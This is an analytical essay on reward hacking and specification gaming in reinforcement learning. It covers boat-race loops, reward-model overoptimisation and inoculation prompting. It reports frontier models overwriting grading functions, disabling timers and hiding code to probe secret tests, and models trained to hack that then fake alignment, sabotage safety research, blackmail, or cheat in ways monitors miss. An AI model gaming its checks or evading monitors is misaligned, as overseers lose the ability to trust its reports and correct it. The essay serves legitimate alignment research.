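The critic's examples differ in how much harm they are likely to do. If the software freezes at random and turns 5 per cent of rewards into zeros, the average reward for every action falls by 5 per cent and the actions keep the same ranking. The errors slow learning but don't favour any particular behaviour. If the evaluator always accepts cubic zirconium, zirconium earns the same reward as diamond, and training will favour it if it is easier to find. A freeze could become just as harmful if the system could cause it and the last reward stayed on the screen.

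The critic also wanted rewards to stay correct in ordinary new situations. A designer who wants this needs a way to estimate which errors training will find.

### The chance of finding a rare error

In the earlier three-action example, the actions earn 1, 0 and an undeserved 10 or 1,000, and the policy takes the third with probability 0.001. A batch of 100 draws usually doesn't include the third action. If the probability stays fixed, the chance that 10,000 draws don't include it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Training runs often include more draws than this, so an error that looks negligible in one batch is almost certain to turn up during training.

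But training changes the probability. When a batch contains only the first two actions, the first becomes more likely and the other two become less likely. In the typical batch described earlier, a single update lowers the third action's probability from 0.001 to about 0.00097. If further updates halve it every 1,000 draws, about 24 per cent of runs will never find the third action. If they halve it every 100 draws, the figure rises to about 87 per cent. The same reward function can therefore produce an exploit in one run and a well-behaved policy in another.

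If the algorithm explores by picking one of the three actions at random in 1 per cent of its draws, the third action's probability stays above one in 300, so a long run will almost certainly find it.

Prior knowledge can matter even more. Suppose an exploit requires typing a particular 20-character command. A program that picks each character at random from 27 possibilities would type it about once in 10²⁸ attempts, but a language model trained on a lot of code might type it once in a thousand. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, therefore lets the model find many errors that a robot starting from random behaviour would almost never encounter.

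Designers often add a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The penalty subtracts β times the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a) from the reward, where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength. The best policy under the penalised reward gives each action a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/β).

If the third action earns 10, this policy takes it 92 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 10 per cent of the time when β is 2. If the action earns 1,000, a β of 2 makes no practical difference. Limiting the action to 10 per cent would then require a β of about 212, and the policy would hardly distinguish the first action from the second. The penalty changes the formal optimum. It works well against modest errors but poorly against enormous ones.

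### A boat and a set of reward models

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route instead of for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

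Each reward in that record could have looked correct on its own, because hitting targets is part of the game. The fault was that the rewards from the loop added up to more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. OpenAI did not establish that this was the highest score possible. The agent could improve the loop gradually, since every target gave points immediately.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation of a flawed reward continues. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy by PPO or by best-of-n sampling,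 which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score was still climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For positive constants α and β that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty), the gold score is

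- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n sampling then does best at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

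Both methods did damage without reaching the proxy's optimum. The best of 60,000 answers from an ordinary language model is far from the highest-scoring text anyone could write. Independent bell-curve errors, like those in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. The errors must have become more harmful as selection continued.

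The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that more capable systems exploit a reward more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the only two sizes compared, reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting policy and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. Their curves show a safe stretch before the gold score falls, as expected from the theory of early stopping discussed earlier.

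Later work has extended the design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against one automated judge and evaluated it with a panel of three others, so that a weakness in the training judge would be less likely to affect the final assessment.

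### The errors that small models find first

Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training AI models, measured discovery more directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its researchers trained a language model of about a billion weights and rewarded it for using a particular word, without telling it about the reward. In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a different word earned the reward in each run.

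| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Training steps until half of responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays exploits but that no level of rarity prevents them. The first claim fits the results, but the second goes beyond them because the rarest word tested, "Tuesday", was not very rare. All the published shares are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in a sample of 640 responses. At that rate, a run of 100 steps with 128 responses per step would produce it about 20 times even without learning.

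The difficulty of the main task also affected how quickly training found the error. In another set of runs, the model had to write about a topic while following rules on length, punctuation and vocabulary, with a hidden reward for including the word "silver". When the score averaged seven of the rules, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 77 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, and 38 when the model got credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never did. The best possible response in all three versions follows the rules that count and includes "silver", but the versions differed in whether the model could still earn more by improving at the main task.

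Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a policy first finds the error with the highest reward or the one it encounters most often. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers taught the policy to produce 14 such patterns at various low rates and measured how often each judge accepted them. They then calculated each pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses per step at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2 per cent of responses and is accepted half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 2.56.

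At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to do so was the pattern with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6. This is good evidence that training starts with the over-rewarded behaviour that is easiest to reach.

Higher-reward errors can take over later in training. In four further runs, the researchers taught the policy two patterns and made the lower-reward one, which was accepted less often, more common. That pattern took hold first every time. In three of the runs, the higher-reward pattern then overtook it and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the higher-reward pattern had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so the lower-reward one remained. The discovery calculation predicts this fourth result when early training makes an exploit less likely. Even the higher-reward patterns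 were not formal optima, because a policy that solved every problem would have received more reward.

Without the deliberate teaching, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, and no pattern took hold in three control runs of 300 steps. The patterns that took hold in the main runs had first earned at least 234 rewards, so one lucky response is far from enough. These results come from one small policy and a list of known patterns, and larger models may find others.

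Exploits became established only on hard problems. The training used group-relative policy optimisation, which gives an accepted bracket a large multiplier when most other answers to the problem fail and a small one when most are correct.

Starting rates do not settle the matter in every setting. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems in which a model could get full reward for a correct solution or for exploiting a loophole. In one version, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the model could write its own. A solution that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the weaker check earned another 3. A correct solution and a successful exploit would therefore both earn 3.5 points, so both are formally optimal.

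How soon exploits became common depended on how training went. Some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts were exploits. Generating more attempts per problem could bring that point forward, and the order of the problems and the learning rate also affected it. The timing also varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this process and used it to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training with the same reward function, exploits became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

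### Exploits by frontier models

Specification gaming means earning a high reward through an unintended solution, without altering the mechanism that computes the reward. Altering that mechanism is called reward tampering. Many researchers, including those at METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, use "reward hacking" for both.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports several cases involving o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that let the scoring system measure the program's running time. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its solutions with one that always reported success.

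Replacing the grading function gave o3 an accuracy of 100 per cent, the highest possible score. A model can therefore reach the formal optimum when the score is capped and the model can alter the scorer. In many runs of a programming-contest task, however, o3 wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored nearby, but they were not. These attempts gained nothing, so they could not have been optimal for that task. METR still counted them as reward hacking because training seemed likely to have instilled the habit.

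METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of tasks called HCAST, but in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. METR suggested this might be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. Instructions made little difference. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to figures reproduced by MIRI, o3 began by planning an exploit in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. The difference is three runs, which could easily be chance.

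o3 was not learning from METR's tasks, so these scores were not rewards. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned during training to exploit errors and applied the habit to similar tasks. If so, the rewards o3 received in training led it to look for errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The earlier calculation, in which a policy finds an exploit by chance once in a thousand draws, would then greatly understate the risk, because a model that reads the scoring code can find a new exploit on its first attempt.

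Developers can penalise the exploits they catch, but the penalty becomes part of the reward function and has errors of its own. METR cites a 2025 OpenAI study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that reasoning models trained not to exploit a task sometimes learned to cheat in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. Exploits that the monitor misses still earn their full reward, so training favours them over the ones it catches. Anyone who relies on the same monitor may then see fewer exploits in the training record.

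By June 2026, exploits had made one model's abilities difficult to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

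| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first ran from 5 to 40 hours, and for the second from 13 to 11,400 hours. The large differences show how much a score can depend on a grader's errors once a model exploits them often, but not that the model had found the best possible exploit on any task.

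In all these cases, people noticed the exploits and could respond. Steven Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Developers train a system and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch the system off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. They could fix the boat race this way, for example by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects the loop to fail once a system can plan around its programmers' attempts to correct it. It would be too late to give the system a low reward after it had copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

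That argument concerns future systems, and none of these experiments tests it. Byrnes also made a forecast about existing systems in the discussion under his essay. He wrote that o3's dishonesty probably reflected a minor training problem, which the large AI companies would correct very soon without new ideas. In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

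## Why the same rewards can teach different behaviour

Experiments with game-playing agents and language models show that equal rewards for the same behaviour can teach different things. The exploits described so far all earned undeserved rewards, but correcting the rewards may therefore not be enough. In the December 2022 thread, Turner replied that what matters is the numbers the reward function outputs on situations that occur in training. This seems to imply that correct rewards would be enough, but the experiments show that other factors also affect what is learned.

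### Correct rewards, unintended goals

CoinRun is a video game in which a character crosses randomly generated levels to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Every reward in training had been correct, but the rewards were as consistent with "go right" as with "get the coin".

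This is goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation, even though it received correct feedback in training and can still do what its designers intended. The definition concerns behaviour, so the system need not contain any representation of a goal.

In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and received repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe its past rewards.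 Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

In another of their examples, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection, but these earned nothing. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so missed apples. Agents trained with the same reward rule but on runs of 100 steps met situations without monsters, and learned to stop collecting shields in them.

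These results are old and come from small agents, and Turner's formula can still be defended against them. The agents failed in situations that training had not covered, so one could say that they only needed more realised rewards. That defence does not work when the test uses the same kind of task as the training.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to add a special case to its program for the wrong test, which the researchers counted as cheating. When a system prompt, the standing instruction given before a task, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers.

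The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining cheats. They trained the model on the resulting 146 honest answers in two ways, either keeping the system prompt that had produced each answer or removing it.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the original prompt cheated less than it had before training. The model trained without that prompt cheated significantly more than the untrained model, although its training data contained no cheating.

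The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In its reasoning for the honest answers, the model mentioned the tests in half of cases, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 per cent. In one answer, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests and then wrote a correct program. These thoughts were a natural response to the original prompt, but once the researchers removed that prompt, training taught the model to think about passing the tests without being asked.

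This follows from the update rule. A language model's reasoning is part of its output, so training on an answer makes the reasoning more likely along with the program, just as the maze robot's bumps into walls become more likely when the run ends with the coin. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses without a reward function. But each step raises the log-probability of a response, which is the same as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1, so every answer had the same multiplier in both versions of the experiment. The main difference from REINFORCE is that the current policy need not have produced the response.

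Training can also pass on a trait through statistical patterns that seem unrelated to it. This usually works best between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Training without the prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often cheated before training, cheated less after training on honest answers. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot be the whole explanation.

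The experiment is small and covers only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The automated judge missed two or three cheats, which the researchers found by hand. They did not train a model on the programs alone, which commenters suggested to confirm that the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

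### The same answers under a different instruction

If removing an instruction can teach a fault, adding one might prevent it. Two groups tried this in 2025 and called the technique inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and removed it before testing the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in three separate runs on the same correct answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it replied in Spanish with almost no capitalised text.

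Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the open model Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added an instruction to the training prompts, such as one asking for code that works only on the provided test. When prompted without the instruction, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs with no such instruction. With two of the four instructions tried, it also solved more problems than the original model, although every program it was trained on hard-coded the answer. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. They averaged the results over five training runs.

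The content of the instruction matters. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse in the coding experiment. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Telling the model that its code often had a subtle error prevented much of this effect, but a nearly identical instruction with no mention of errors did not.

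Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A model with two adjustable numbers, b and c, shows how this could work. Let the probability of a Spanish reply be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is b + c when the training instruction is present and b alone when it is absent. At the start, b is −4, so the model replies in Spanish 1.8 per cent of the time without the instruction. Each Spanish training example raises b and c equally, in proportion to 1 minus the current probability of Spanish. Training stops once this probability reaches 99 per cent with the instruction present.

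| Instruction during training | Initial value of c | Spanish replies without the instruction, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 57% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 7 | 4% |

The relevant instruction already makes Spanish 95 per cent likely, so there is little left to learn, and b rises only from −4 to −3.2. The irrelevant instruction also gives some protection, because c absorbs half of the change. This fits the finding in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training. Longer training weakens the protection. If training continues until Spanish is 99.99 per cent likely under the relevant instruction, the 4 per cent figure rises to 29 per cent. Anthropic likewise reports that more passes through the data sometimes reduced the effect.

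The calculation also predicts that an instruction will protect better if it draws out more of the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet they still protected it. Small changes in wording can also matter. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced a model's later tendency to agree with wrong solutions, but "respond as if" was much less effective. A calculation with two numbers can't capture everything an instruction does, but it does show that a model can learn different behaviour from the same rewards.

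The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. In the toy model, c is still high after training, so restoring the instruction restores the Spanish. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training, could still bring out malicious answers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts do this more strongly when they put the network in an internal state similar to its state during training. This is a correlation, measured for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that uses an invented word as the label. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with the ordinary prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

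Inoculation can have a large effect in reinforcement learning too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a flaw in nearly 100 per cent of attempts with the training instruction, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. Someone who read only the rewards and answers from that training would wrongly expect the models to cheat habitually, just as someone who read only the 146 honest answers given to GPT-4o-mini would wrongly expect an honest model. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation protected only partly against exploits learned through reinforcement.

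### When learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to misbehave on a narrow training task can begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. Models that learned to cheat also faked agreement with their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the system prompt during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misconduct did not follow. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe using this technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

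In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its prompt contained hints about both. They trained five copies under each condition and averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system being installed and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

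Copies that learned to cheat had misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Copies that never learned to cheat showed no similar increase in misconduct during training. Other copies, trained with an instruction that called cheating "aligned behavior in this case", also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had not. In a further control, training on the same problems with the flaws repaired also led to less misconduct.

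Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea before training by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own exploits. But after reinforcement learning, the four copies that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every copy without the documents. Chance alone would separate groups of five and four runs this cleanly once in 126 times. The result suggests that the model's stated opinion was a poor guide to the reasons it acted on, since otherwise the documents should have worked at least as well as the instruction.

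The documents had already increased misconduct on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. When other documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new link more easily than break the existing one between cheating and bad character.

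Other attempts with open models have had different results. Jose and Stastny mention an external replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. When researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, the models learned many kinds of exploit and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks. But they showed almost no new misconduct where there was no score to gain. The misconduct did not spread even when, partway through training, researchers added a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe. The models may have learned separate tricks from the varied tasks instead of a general character, but nobody has established why the results differ.

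The reinforcement-learning experiments are also less controlled than the supervised ones. An instruction that permits cheating can make a model discover exploits sooner, which changes the realised rewards even though the grading rule stays the same. The supervised experiments use identical responses with and without the instruction, so they are better evidence that context alone can change what a model learns.

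### What a reward reinforces

In the update rule, the reward is only a multiplier. The direction of the weight change depends partly on the situation, including the instruction, so the same response with the same reward can push the weights in a different direction when the instruction is different.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that two reward functions with the same outputs produce the same network, because that proof kept the network's inputs the same.

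Turner's reply in the thread therefore correctly identifies which part of a reward function causes learning, but it does not fully explain what the system will learn. His longer account supplies much of the missing explanation. There he says that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A system that solves a problem honestly after looking for a way to cheat may thus learn to look for ways to cheat. In a comment on the GPT-4o-mini experiment, Turner called the result "a win for the frame" and wrote that training had reinforced both the model's choice and its reasons for making it.

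A commenter under the same post pointed out that "reasons" could mean either the reasoning a model writes down or the computation inside the network that produced those words. Training makes the written reasoning more likely, and the experiment supports this directly. But training does not necessarily strengthen the computation that produced it, because an update moves the weights in whichever direction most efficiently makes the same output more likely. If the maze robot turns left because it recognises gold, for example, the update might mainly strengthen a tendency to turn left at that junction.

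The mathematics partly supports Turner's version. In a standard network, a weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds into it, so inactive parts change little. But many parts are active at once, including some that had no influence on the action. The update rule therefore does not imply that a reward reinforces whatever computation produced the action. That claim is a useful approximation that researchers need to test.

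This confirmation took more than two years, not the one year Turner had allowed the chisel view in 2022. He says the view helped him predict and encourage the research, but admits that his prediction was not very precise. Another commenter, Oliver Daniels, objected that people had widely discussed systems that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons before 2022. That is true of goal misgeneralisation, in which the unintended goal itself earns the reward. But in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the model learned to think about how to pass a faulty test even though this did nothing to make its answers honest.

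A designer could not have predicted these results from the formal optimum either. An instruction that permits cheating changes neither the tests nor the highest possible score. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the selection rule favoured honest programs, so its optimum was honest too. To predict what these models would learn, the designer would have needed to examine the prompts and the reasoning as well as the rewards.

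### Less control over the result

A reviewer of Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment accepted that loss functions shape networks without directly setting their goals, but did not see why this should make alignment easier. The reviewer argued that if the reward does not determine what a system will value, designers have "even less control" over it, and the likely result is a strange set of values that nobody could have predicted from the training recipe. Another reviewer expected that any plan based on the chisel view would rely heavily on inspecting networks during training, so that designers could see which values were forming and change the rewards in time.

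Turner had addressed much of this in the essay's dialogue with an imagined opponent. The opponent says that designers know far more about controlling reward functions than about controlling the values a system learns, and Turner agrees. But he denies that the traditional plan avoids the problem, because a system that cares only about its objective function would also need a particular internal structure, which designers would have to know how to produce. He thinks people overlook this requirement because nobody has described such a system in detail. If he is right, designers lose no control by abandoning the traditional plan, because they never had the control it appeared to offer.

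He doubts that anyone will be able to predict, before powerful systems arrive, exactly which concepts a given network and training set will produce, but he still expects useful progress from studying how training produces them.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks an accurate reward function would settle what a system values. It is a weaker reply to the reviewer's worry that the outcome is hard to predict, and the later experiments support that worry. With only a sentence in the prompt, inoculation prompting gives designers a kind of control they can't get from the reward function. But its success can depend on a single word, and tens of thousands of documents with the same message made Llama worse.

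Rewarding good reasons directly is also difficult. The obvious method is to have a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalise any mention of cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat without mentioning it, as Baker and colleagues found at OpenAI.

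## Whether trained systems pursue the reward itself

A model that cheats without mentioning it may have learned a few tricks that its monitor misses, or it may be choosing its actions by working out what the monitor will accept. Much of the dispute over whether to analyse a reward function by its formal optimum depends on how often training produces systems of the second kind.

Suppose two robots have trained in the maze and behaved identically. Both usually fetch the coin, and neither has ever entered the dead end. One has learned to go for coins, and the other to do whatever it expects to earn a reward. Someone shows them a map with the button marked on it. The coin-seeking robot keeps fetching coins, while the reward-seeking robot walks to the button on its next run and presses it twelve times, although it has never received a reward for pressing it.

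If the button had been locked before training, training would still have produced the same reward-seeking robot, but the robot would have acted differently once the map showed the lock. Such a system can search for and find a flaw that never affected its training, so the designer again needs the robust grader that Turner hoped to do without.

### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems like the reward-seeking robot. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so the agent need not have an explicit idea of reward.

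Turner's main argument follows from his view that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening, but Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press it, because thoughts about the button have never guided its rewarded actions. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying.

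Some theorems guarantee that a learner will learn the optimal policy. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he once thought that trained agents pursue reward. He now thinks the theorems' conditions fail outside small problems. Value iteration carries a large reward back through every situation that leads to it, so a person who learned this way would cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real agents don't try every action, and an agent that did would soon die as a result.

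Turner disputes the common objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, then training also selects for reaching red objects.

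A small calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose a network starts with a tendency to do what the user wants and a weaker tendency to do what the grader rewards, in a ratio of nine to one. Each round of training multiplies a tendency's strength by e^(0.1r), where r is the reward for acting on it. If both tendencies always receive the same reward, the ratio never changes. But suppose the grader is wrong in 1 per cent of tasks, and in those tasks the weaker tendency receives a reward of 1 and the stronger receives 0. The weaker tendency then gains on the stronger by an average factor of e^0.001 per round, and the two are equal after about 2,200 rounds.

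So Turner's reply is strongest when the training record contains no errors. Each error favours pleasing the grader, but it equally favours a narrow habit of exploiting that error. If the errors are varied, a general tendency to please the grader gains from all of them, while each narrow habit gains from only one. Turner made a similar point in 2022, writing that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward more consistently than it reinforces thinking about any single task.

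Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this kind of reasoning in their behavioural selection model of December 2025. In this model, a system's likely motivations are those that would cause the behaviour that training selects. Reward-seeking fits well, but so do scheming for long-term influence and a loose mixture of drives that happens to score highly. Which of these emerges depends partly on what the network was already inclined to learn, so the model can only narrow the possibilities.

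Turner did expect intelligent agents to develop weaker, secondary values related to reward, and wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. He later explained that the note describes what he had analysed, and that he thinks the essay's lesson applies more widely.

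### Planners and AlphaZero

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, considers the model-free case narrow and largely obsolete, and says it covers neither people nor today's language models. His main counterexample is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. A tree search then explores many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict game results. This method is called expert iteration.

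Branwen describes the network as only a store of earlier search results. With enough search, the program would reach the real end of every possible game, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. He points out that such programs give up stones or territory to make victory more certain when they are ahead, and take large risks when they are behind. Their reward depends only on winning, and they abandon other signs of success that conflict with it.

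Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, so the program may be pursuing something that only correlated with winning in the past. He agreed that reward would be the target of a system that worked mostly by searching directly for reward. A commenter on his 2022 essay thought reward could appropriately be called the target of any agent that plans by optimising a reward function, but doubted that the question had a useful yes-or-no answer.

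A reply to that comment, apparently by Steven Byrnes, also stressed learned estimates. An inventor can judge a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, but nobody could write a reward function that scores such an idea. A capable planner must therefore rely on its own estimate of how promising the idea is. That estimate may never match the reward, because there are too many possible actions to explore and some are irreversible.

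In the maze, the robot's behaviour depends on how its planner scores imagined runs. If it applies the reward function itself, it finds the twelve presses at once. If it uses estimates learned from its 1,000 real runs, nothing in those estimates points to a reward at the dead end, so it goes for the coin. After one accidental press, its estimates for the dead end rise and its plans start to lead back there.

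Branwen's description seems right for Go, because the rules give the true reward at the end of every imagined game and millions of practice games keep correcting the estimates. It is less convincing for a system that designs microscopes, because such a system can't finish most of its imagined projects or look up their true reward.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Another commenter under the 2022 essay objected to its title, because "the optimization target" could mean the target of the learning algorithm or of the policy that the algorithm produces. Biologists can say that evolution favours genes that spread without implying that people want to spread their genes. The commenter proposed always saying which target is meant. A researcher who worked at CHAI from 2017 to 2021 later traced much of the confusion to the similar phrases "optimised for", "optimal for" and "optimising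 for".

| Claim | What it would mean in the maze |
|---|---|
| Training optimised the policy for reward | The updates made rewarded runs more likely |
| The policy is optimal for reward | The robot presses the button twelve times |
| The policy is optimising for reward | The robot chooses its route by predicting what will earn reward |

A robot that has simply learned to fetch coins satisfies the first description and neither of the others.

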